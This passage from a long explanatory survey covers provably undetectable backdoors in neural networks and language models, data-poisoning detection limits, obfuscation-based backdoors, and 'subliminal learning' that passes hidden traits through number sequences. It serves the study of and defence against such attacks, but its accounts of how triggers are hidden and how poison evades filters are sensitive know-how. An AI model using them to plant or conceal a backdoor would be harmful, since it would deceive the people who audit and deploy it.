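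Known efficient algorithms need a planted group of roughly √n people, or about 1,000 in this crowd. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) recounts that decades of effort have produced none that works for much smaller groups. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on such groups. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed in 2013 that an efficient test for sparse PCA would also solve the puzzle in cases that researchers believe are hard. This assumption is stronger than the one about lattices, because it requires the puzzle to be hard on typical random graphs, not only in the worst cases.

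### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for a direction in which the numbers inside a model vary unusually. Poisoned training examples often create such a direction, but the lattice-based backdoor does not, because its hidden pattern has almost no effect on the variance.

For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 can be restricted to whole numbers, each with a probability proportional to the height of the curve at that number. A histogram would show wide gaps between the values, but the mean is still 0, and the variance is about 0.9999998, compared with 1 for the full curve. Someone who measured only the variance would need tens of trillions of samples to notice the difference.

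In the lattice-based construction, the first-layer weights have gaps like these along the secret direction and follow an ordinary bell curve along the others. A histogram along the secret direction would expose the tampering, but the variance doesn't reveal that direction. Trying directions one by one doesn't work either, because the gaps blur unless the guess is very accurate, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with d.

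If the lattice assumption holds, every other efficient test must fail too. There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on cryptography. Before the work on CLWE, researchers studied closely related patterns, nicknamed "gaussian pancakes" after the thin layers in which the numbers lie. They proved that methods based only on averages over the samples need more than a polynomial amount of work to detect these layers. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as a sign that many families of tests, including spectral ones, may fail.

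The ReLU construction raises the variance of the weights along one direction. But random weights also vary more in some directions than in others by chance, and the planted excess can be too small to stand out from these fluctuations.

### What the theorems take for granted

All three theorems concern a supplier who controls the training, or at least the random numbers used in it. A branch that only contributes loan records controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning alone probably can't produce a backdoor as well hidden as theirs, since spectral tests can detect the traces it leaves. They base this judgement on existing defences and don't prove it. An insider at the developer could be more dangerous than a contributor, because the white-box attacks only require replacing the random number generator, without changing the data or the rest of the training code.

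The definition also depends on an agreed Train. If the bank orders "a good classifier" and leaves the method to the supplier, there is no clean distribution to compare with, and "undetectable" loses its exact meaning. The bank is then worse off, because it has even less to check the classifier against.

A bank can detect tampering more easily if it supplies the random numbers itself. Once the data, the program and the random numbers are fixed, honest training can produce only one network, provided that the computers round numbers in the same way. Any other network is evidence of a mistake or tampering. To check, the bank must either repeat the training, which it hired the supplier to avoid, or get a proof that the supplier did it correctly.

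The two white-box theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights never change. Developers of modern networks also start from random weights but then adjust every layer, which could destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Researchers have since proved white-box results for some deeper networks. The signature theorem applies to networks of any depth.

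The size of the input also matters, because the proofs describe what happens as models grow. If a loan application consists of five numbers, the hidden lattice problem has at most five dimensions, and a laptop could solve it. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, but the supplier wants to change as few of them as possible. In the lattice theorem, the key alters about d^ε of the d numbers, where ε can be any value above zero. With d = 784 and ε = ½, that is about 28 pixels. A smaller ε makes the change less conspicuous but leaves a smaller secret to search for. The theorem gives no figure for how large d must be to keep the backdoor safe from a determined inspector.

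### A key that is hardly worth having

A later observation casts doubt on how useful the lattice-based backdoor is to an attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) defines a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key allows with the best that an efficient attacker can do without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. The lattice-based backdoor's strength is below 1, so someone who has the network but no key can efficiently do better than the supplier can with it. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

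Goldwasser and colleagues argued that naturally occurring adversarial examples require much larger changes to the input than the backdoor key does, about √d compared with d^ε. For this construction, that difference doesn't hold against an attacker who can read the weights.

The theorem still holds, since it is only about whether an inspector can detect the tampering. Together with Christ and Gunn's observation, it implies that the attack without a key works about equally well on clean networks. If the attack succeeded on backdoored networks but failed on clean ones, an inspector could use it to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. The bank's classifier would therefore have been easy to fool even if the supplier had been honest.

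The key is convenient for the supplier because it works on every application and customers can use it without a copy of the network. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can steal the key by subtracting one from the other, and can then use it on any other application. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, but it isn't white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

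### What the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 change

The assumptions behind these theorems are unproven. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, so confidence in these assumptions comes mostly from failed attempts to break them. AI models have recently made such attempts far more powerful.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

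The announcement matters for the signature theorem only if the supplier uses an affected signature scheme. Anyone able to forge signatures in that scheme could also find inputs that activate the backdoor. But the theorem works with any secure scheme, so the supplier could switch to another, such as one of NIST's post-quantum signatures. The theorem would have no secure scheme to use only if one-way functions did not exist, and weaknesses in some systems do not come close to showing that.

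Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November, are closer to the assumption behind the first white-box theorem. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the papers concern structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make encryption more efficient. For some problems on these lattices, the papers give a quantum algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of the structured part. The algorithm is slower than a polynomial-time one but far faster than an exponential-time one.

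The attack still requires far too much computation to be practical. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who reviewed the papers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the NIST standards.

The backdoor theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any special structure, so an algorithm for one special family doesn't solve the rest. CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on the main cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundations. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, even though these require larger keys.

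Goldwasser (2026), the backdoor paper's first author, also writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her assessment matches that of the independent reviewers.

Neither announcement affects the ReLU theorem, because the planted clique puzzle isn't part of the cryptography that protects the internet or of the work on lattices.

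The discoveries make it harder to treat any of these assumptions as permanent. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That expectation is hard to maintain after the December announcement. If someone broke the lattice assumption, the theorem would no longer rule out an efficient detector, but an inspector would still have to build one. A bank that had kept a copy of its classifier could then use the detector to test it again.

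## How far the undetectability proofs reach into modern models

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues stay hidden only because certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, so a breakthrough in mathematics could expose them. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that would stay hidden even after such a breakthrough. Their theorem covers networks with many layers, but only if those layers meet conditions that few modern models satisfy. Other researchers have tried to extend the proofs to image classifiers and language models, but each extension has required a compromise.

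### The best possible test

Suppose a supplier is equally likely to deliver a clean model or a backdoored one. Let p(M) be the probability that the clean procedure produces a particular model M, and q(M) the probability that the backdoored procedure produces it. The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the differences over all possible models:

TV = ½ × ( |q(M₁) − p(M₁)| + |q(M₂) − p(M₂)| + … )

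TV is 0 if both procedures produce every model with the same probability, and 1 if no model can come from both. (An integral replaces the sum when the weights can take any value in a continuous range.)

The best test flags a model whenever q(M) is larger than p(M). Flagging M adds q(M) to the detection rate and p(M) to the false alarm rate, so it widens the gap between the two rates only if q(M) is larger. Under this rule, the gap is the sum of all the positive differences. Since the probabilities for each procedure add up to 1, the positive and negative differences balance, and the positive ones make up half the total. The gap therefore equals TV. An inspector is right with probability ½ plus half the gap, so the best possible test is right with probability

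½ + TV/2.

For example, suppose only three models are possible. The clean procedure produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the backdoored procedure with 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. The best test flags only the third model, which gives the test a detection rate of 30%, a false alarm rate of 20% and an accuracy of 55%.

This limit holds however much computing power the inspector has. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance (TV) is close to 0. A computationally undetectable backdoor can have a TV close to 1, because it only has to evade efficient tests.

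### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot expose

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, using random weights from a bell curve. Training never changes these weights.
- The later layers are well-conditioned, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much. Training can otherwise adjust them freely.
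- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that every efficient training procedure of this kind has a backdoored version, which differs from the clean one only in the random numbers for the first layer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models is about √(m/n). If standard lattice problems are hard, the key holder's advantage over any efficient attacker without the key grows like 2^(n/m).

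The key is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding it to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged, because the first layer turns the key into m numbers that are all extremely close to zero.

Clean networks have such lists too. There are 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s, and the first layer maps each one to only m numbers, so some of the results are very near zero by chance. The dishonest supplier's only advantage is knowing one of these lists. The backdoored procedure is more likely to produce first layers that have more of them, but the proof shows that nearly all random first layers have almost the same number. This bias therefore hardly changes the probabilities, which keeps TV small.

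Cryptography protects the key holder's advantage here but doesn't hide the backdoor. If someone found an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, others might be able to find their own lists in both clean and backdoored networks, but they still couldn't tell which networks a supplier had tampered with.

For a network with n = 10,000 inputs, enough for a 100 × 100 pixel image, and m = 100 first-layer outputs, TV is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best possible test is therefore right about 55% of the time. The key holder's advantage is around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. The full formula also divides this advantage by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch differences, but the advantage remains enormous if that factor is modest.

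An inspector with limited computing power can still get close to the limit. Bogdanov and colleagues show that adding up the squares of the first-layer weights is as good as any test, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, the sum for a clean network averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Tampering lowers the average by about 100, so this test is right about 51% of the time.

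Such a small edge could still add up over many models. If a supplier delivered about 2,200 of these networks, either all clean or all backdoored with a new key each time, an inspector could average the sums and tell which was the case about 95% of the time. The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this weakness because it leaves an efficient inspector only a negligible edge. The difference hardly matters to a bank that buys a single network.

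### Making different inputs look alike

The key lets its holder produce a changed input that the network treats almost exactly like the original. The holder can't choose the network's output, so they can't use the key to turn "deny" into "approve". The key could do harm where people rely on a network to notice differences. For example, if a bank used a network to check whether a scanned contract matches the copy on file, the key holder could alter the scan and the network would still report a match. The holder couldn't use the key to rewrite a clause, though, because the key determines the alteration, which raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same amount.

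The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, because they have to reduce many numbers to a few possible answers. A layer that does this erases differences between inputs, which breaks the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tried their method on an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They trained it on small pictures of clothes. A simple classifier that used these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the conditions and still be useful.

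This network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. It has 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a bound of 0.57 would allow the best test to be right up to 79% of the time. The researchers left determining the actual total variation distance for future work.

In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the key was roughly a billion times stronger than anything three search methods could find without it, far more than the theorem guarantees. The researchers explain that a key this strong gives up statistical undetectability. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

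### Tampering before training or after it

Modern developers adjust every layer, and this affects the proofs differently depending on when the supplier tampers.

A supplier could tamper with the random starting weights and then train the whole network honestly. If no efficient test can recognise the tampered starting weights, none can recognise the finished network either. Otherwise an inspector could efficiently test any starting weights by training a network from them and testing the result. This argument holds for any efficient training procedure, though training may remove the backdoor.

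In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used ordinary scientific software to build the lattice-based, fixed-layer backdoor. They ran statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models, but this result is much weaker than the theorem, which covers every efficient test. By default, they also drew the weights from an approximation of the distribution in the proof, and they did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems. Their work mainly shows that the construction doesn't need special cryptographic tools.

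A supplier who tampers with a finished model can check that the backdoor works, but it is hard to prove that nobody can detect it. Such a proof requires comparing backdoored models with the distribution of models that clean training would produce, and for a pretrained model nobody knows that distribution. The weights depend on the data, the order of the examples, the training settings and the random numbers used, and no formula gives the probability of each outcome. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) identifies describing this distribution as an open problem. A developer could sample it by training the same model repeatedly, but this would be prohibitively expensive for a large model.

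The missing distribution also hinders inspectors. Someone who downloads a model and finds an odd pattern in its weights doesn't know how often clean training produces the same pattern, so they can't work out the false alarm rate. The lack of an undetectability proof therefore doesn't mean detection is easy.

### Obfuscating the whole model

One way around the missing distribution is to scramble every model before release using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) applies this technique to neural networks by converting them into logical circuits and back.

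They prove that if this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a supplier can hide a backdoor in any network that it then obfuscates. Roughly, the argument starts from a check that no input can pass. Adding this check doesn't change the model's outputs, so obfuscation hides whether the check is there. One-way functions make it infeasible to tell a check that nobody can pass from one that only the supplier can pass. An efficient detector would therefore have to break either the obfuscation or a one-way function.

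This backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a natural training procedure could allow both. The procedure here is hardly natural, though, because honest suppliers must obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. The theorem does not cover a bank that insists on an unobfuscated network.

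Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the result to language models. A photograph can carry a secret message in the least significant digits of its pixels, but a prompt has no such digits, so the extension assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge them far from practical because obfuscation is very inefficient.

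### Two attempts on real image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 deal with the kinds of image classifier people use in practice. Both cover convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and Vision Transformers, which use the same basic design as most language models.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give a proof that starts from a trained classifier. They create their own clean distribution by adding a little random noise to the weights of the classifier's last layers. The backdoored version has the same noise plus some extra variation in a secret direction. Anyone who could tell the two versions apart could also solve sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 theorem for ReLU networks.

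The argument depends on counting the noisy copy as clean. Choudhary and colleagues prove that if the original classifier is confident enough about nearly all inputs, the noise almost never changes its answers. In their experiments, the original and the noisy copy agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. They conclude that any sound detector must pass the noisy copy, and so must pass the backdoored version almost as often.

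Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy isn't a naturally occurring model. This matters if an inspector can recognise the noise. A detector that rejected every model with such noise would be unsound by Choudhary and colleagues' standard, since it would reject harmless copies. But a bank might still use it if honest suppliers never add noise. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, although nobody has shown that one would work on trained weights.

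The experiments raise another doubt. An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy, but on one standard set of images, the backdoor cut the average accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the noise alone left it unchanged. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could usually tell the two versions apart with a few thousand test images. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow wider, and its guarantee evidently doesn't hold for these networks. The Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points on the same images.

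Sparse PCA also gives a weaker guarantee than lattices. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the gap between the detection and false alarm rates shrinks towards zero, but not how fast, so they can't call it negligible. The planted clique conjecture behind sparse PCA has the same limitation. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption on a version of the conjecture that rules out only gaps above one third, and a gap of one third would let an inspector be right two times out of three.

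Eggen and colleagues' backdoor strengthens one of the internal directions that already separate one class from another in a trained classifier, such as ships from trucks. Since the direction isn't random, an inspector could estimate it, so the sparse PCA proof doesn't apply. The researchers conjecture, but don't claim to prove, that for some settings no practical test would be much use, because ordinary training creates similar patterns. They can't yet say which settings.

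The backdoor sent between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class, but clean models often put the same images in that class too. In one Vision Transformer, the backdoor raised the share of triggered cars classified as trucks only from 91% to 95%. In another, which classified blood cells, it raised the trigger's success rate from 0% to 89%.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

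A supplier may not care whether an inspector notices the tampering, as long as nobody can discover what it does. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues backdoored transformer language models by building cryptographic functions into their weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can elicit the backdoor even with white-box access, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore notice unusual structure in the weights and still be unable to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

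Similarly, login systems store a scrambled version of each password, so someone who steals the file can check a guess but can't simply read the password. This protects only passwords that are hard to guess, so a trigger must also be long and unpredictable, which rules out dates, common words and most topics. Ordinary users are therefore very unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra make a similar trade-off for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They run the signature check from the 2022 black-box theorem alongside modern networks and hide the signatures in the image's pixels. The undetectability guarantee still holds only against inspectors with black-box access.

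| Work | Models covered | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, well-conditioned later layers and whole-number inputs | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | Statistically undetectable with white-box access |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions, plus steganography for language | Computationally undetectable with white-box access |
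| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, including transformers | Hardness of sparse PCA; a noisy copy counts as clean | No efficient white-box test keeps a fixed edge as layers grow |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, including transformers | No clean models available for comparison | Conjecture only |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Standard cryptography | No efficient search finds the trigger; tampering may be visible |
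| Ngo and colleagues | Image classifiers with a signature check | Secure digital signatures | Computationally undetectable with black-box access |

### What this means for large language models

No theorem establishes whether a supplier can hide a white-box undetectable backdoor in a large language model with ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

The statistical theorem doesn't apply to these models. They meet its requirement of discrete inputs, but training changes their first layer, and their later layers can erase differences between inputs. The obfuscation theorem covers language models, but only in a form that is unusable in practice.

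The 2022 black-box theorem is the strongest result that applies to an ordinary deployment. If a bank uses a language model to read long loan applications and answer "approve" or "deny", the model is a classifier, so its supplier could add a signature-based backdoor that the bank could not find by submitting applications and reading the answers.

Experiments on language models provide a different kind of evidence. Hughes and colleagues' search methods missed triggers that had no cryptographic protection, so those failures don't show whether a better tool could find them.

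The image results may carry over to language, but this is also a conjecture. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to text but tested it only on images. Choudhary and colleagues say their undetectability proof doesn't depend on the task, because it concerns only the weights. They leave open whether a working trigger exists for text. Their method finds a trigger by slightly changing the brightness of pixels, and a word can't be changed slightly in the same way.

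## Poisoned examples that cannot be told from ordinary data

Two hypothetical banks each have a file of 500,000 past loans, and by coincidence the files are identical. In each, 500 applicants asked for a sum ending in 7413, and nearly all of their records are labeled "approve". At the first bank, these records come from farmers who honestly applied for loans to buy the local dealer's $27,413 tractor. At the second, a dishonest branch invented them.

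A screening tool that reads only the file has the same input at both banks, so it flags both files with the same probability. Its detection rate on this pair therefore equals its false alarm rate, however much computing power it has. Inspecting the classifier doesn't help either, because the same training program, file and random numbers produce the same classifier.

If the dishonest branch produces each possible file about as often as honest business does, the backdoor is statistically undetectable. Unlike the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, it requires no cryptography and no control over training.

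Finished models can pose the same problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, imagine a classifier that approves one secret application and denies all others. An attacker who chose that classifier changes it to approve a different random application instead. The attacker then submits the old application, which the classifier now denies. An inspector sees a classifier that approves one random application and an unrelated application that it denies, exactly as they would with an untouched classifier and an ordinary customer.

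### A trigger is one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, apply this reasoning to image data. Their argument has four premises:

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is also a feature.
2. Training uses features that help predict the labels, regardless of how the link arose.
3. Some features in untampered data already work as triggers.
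4. Nobody has a mathematical description of natural images that would show which features don't belong.

It follows that a detector can't separate triggers from other features unless its designer assumes something about the data or the attack.

The evidence for natural triggers comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues also pasted hats onto training pictures of cats. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the classifier more likely to answer "cat". The poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, and cats in hats occur in real photographs.

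The premise about natural images is the easiest to challenge, since a defender may know a lot about a narrower kind of data. But that knowledge is an assumption too. Khaddaj and colleagues found one behind every type of defence they examined:

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence makes them overlap |
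| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attack's success. Let g(k) be a model's average score on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. (The score measures how strongly the model favours the example's label, and the average leaves out examples used in training.) The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such example:

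s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose p training examples contain the trigger. The assumption is that, for some fixed fraction a and margin δ > 0, the trigger's strength at k = ap is at least δ greater than that of every other feature that appears in p examples. The justification given is that a stronger feature would make a better trigger.

To find the strongest feature, they train many models on random parts of the data and estimate how much each training example contributes to the score on every other example. They then look for the group of p examples that contribute most to one another's scores, compared with the contributions from the rest of the data. They prove that this group is exactly the set of examples with the trigger if the assumption holds and

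δ > 2pC ε^½ n^¼.

Here n is the number of training examples, ε bounds the mean squared error of the estimates, and C is a constant. Finding the group exactly is NP-hard in general and requires knowing p, so they used an approximate search. It worked well against all eight attacks they tried, but it required training 100,000 small models for each.

The assumption initially failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the data still contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

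A bigger difficulty is that even clean data has a strongest feature. At the honest bank, the search might well pick out the tractor loans. An inspector can use the search to decide which records to suspect if an attack took place, but not to determine whether one did.

### No detector works against every attack

An inspector could know everything about clean data and still fail to detect poisoning, as Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, a training set contains N independent records, and a coin toss decides whether it is attacked. Clean records follow a distribution P₀. In an attack, each record has a probability γ of coming from a different distribution, P_b.

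The inspector has the training set and knows the clean distribution P₀ but not the poisoned distribution P_b. A detector has error α if it gives the wrong answer with probability at most α for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. When β is small, someone who knew both distributions could nearly always tell which one a single record came from.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if β is above zero and the number of possible records is infinite, no detector has an error below ½, so none beats guessing. If there are K possible records, an error of α requires

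N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

For large K, this is roughly √(βK ln(1/(2α))).

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all K records are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker takes all the poison from a secret random list of βK records. An inspector who had the list could easily spot the poison, but without it the only clue is that the listed records come up too often. If N is far below √(βK), the attacker probably won't use any record twice. The poison then looks just like random picks from all K records, so every detector fails against some list.

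The small loan classifier that uses only the requested sum, income and age has 2 × 10¹³ possible records, counting both labels. For β = 0.001 and an error of 10%, the formula gives a minimum of about 180,000 records, so it doesn't rule out a detector for a bank with 500,000. Adding 50 characters of name and address raises the minimum to about 10⁴¹ records. For the handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of 10⁹⁴².

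Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that a detector exists. A second theorem does guarantee one if

α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²).

With 20 possible records, a tenth of the data poisoned, and the same α and β, about 120,000 records are enough. With 2 × 10¹³ possible records, the guarantee requires more than 10²⁷ records. The theorems do not settle the cases between the two bounds.

The impossibility result also covers inspectors who have a clean sample instead of P₀, or only the trained model instead of the data. But it applies to detectors that must work for every clean distribution and every sufficiently different P_b, including poison that has no useful effect on the model. Real loan records are not spread evenly over all possible records, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular cases.

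They also give an example in which the poison does have an effect. Their detector reduces each labelled example to one number and checks whether those numbers follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the formula can flip an example's label and shift its other values so that the distribution of these numbers stays the same. Altering about half of 150 examples this way changed the classifier's decisions, and the detector missed the poisoning.

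### Room for a second rule

A backdoor also requires a classifier that can learn the attacker's rule without getting honest cases wrong. Suppose a bank multiplies each field of a loan application by a weight, adds up the results, and approves the application if the total is positive. If every honest applicant asks for a whole number of dollars, the cents field is always zero and its weight doesn't affect the decision. An attacker can add records of unqualified applicants who ask for amounts with nonzero cents, all labelled "approve", and training can fit those records by raising the weight on cents.

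Manoj and Blum (2021) define memorization capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs to which the available classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. For linear classifiers, if data with d fields vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. It can be zero if clean data fill the whole input space.

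Their main theorem is that a successful attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least one, counting only groups that the attacker can create by adding a permitted trigger to clean inputs. It holds under these conditions:

- There are two classes, and neither is extremely rare.
- At least one available classifier labels every input correctly.
- Permitted triggers don't change the right answer for clean inputs.
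- Training picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training data.

When an attack exists in this setting, the number of poisoned examples it needs does not depend on how many clean loan records the bank has, so collecting more clean records doesn't weaken the attack.

The bank has a defence if it knows which triggers are possible. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong for at least one possible trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that the bank can, with high probability, either learn a classifier with low robust error or reject the training set as corrupt. This requires enough data, a method for minimising robust error on the training set, and a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is) for the robust error. The defence works because poisoned records contradict honest ones once the bank requires that a trigger not change the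 answer.

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out poison and learning robustly are nearly equivalent, given enough clean data and a target error ε of at most 1/10:

- **From filtering to learning.** Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned. If a filter keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the clean examples and leaves data on which some classifier has a robust error of about ε, the bank can learn a classifier with a robust error of about ε on new data.
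- **From learning to filtering.** Suppose a share α of the data is poisoned, with α at most 1/6. If a method can learn a classifier with robust error ε even when a share 2α is poisoned, the bank can use it to build a filter. Minimising robust error on the filtered data then gives a classifier with a robust error of about ε.

The equivalence between filtering out poison and training a model that tolerates it is about whether the data are sufficient for each task. It extends to computing time only if there is an efficient way to minimise robust error. Under these conditions, a bank can't avoid the filtering problem by finding a training method that tolerates poison, because that method would itself provide a filter.

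### Traits passed on through strings of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that show no visible sign of it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model, which starts from the same base model, then trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. Afterwards, it often names owls as its favourite animal.

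The size of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training adjusted all its weights, but 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on to them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA add-ons. But Feng and colleagues later found that student models that adjust all their weights can also pick up the trait, given far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same result when researchers directly altered the teacher's internal activity.

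Nief and colleagues found that an opening message can act much like a trigger. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using the opening message "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same message, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about its preferences. Without the message, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for the model before this training.

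### Why a shared starting point matters

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists two parts of Cloud and colleagues' account: the condition that teacher and student share a starting point, and a theorem about a single training step. The reasoning behind such a theorem is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change v. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about Jv, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's output, its weights move in the direction JᵀJv. This direction never points away from v, because

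v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher's weights even if the inputs are only numbers. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different J, and the argument fails.

In the experiments above, the teacher has an instruction rather than different weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction acts largely like a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar list. When they removed this addition while the teacher was generating data, the effect nearly vanished. Other models represent the same trait differently, so the data have much less effect on them. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

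Two related methods don't need a shared starting point. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used short answers to ordinary questions instead of numbers, and removed every answer that seemed to favour the chosen subject. The preference still passed between model families. None of their four main filter settings caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers, even when the filters were given a full description of the attack.

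The other method, logit-linear selection, picks examples from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers, favouring pairs that fit a hidden instruction. Every example is genuine, so checking them one by one for forgeries would find nothing.

### Do real attackers leave traces?

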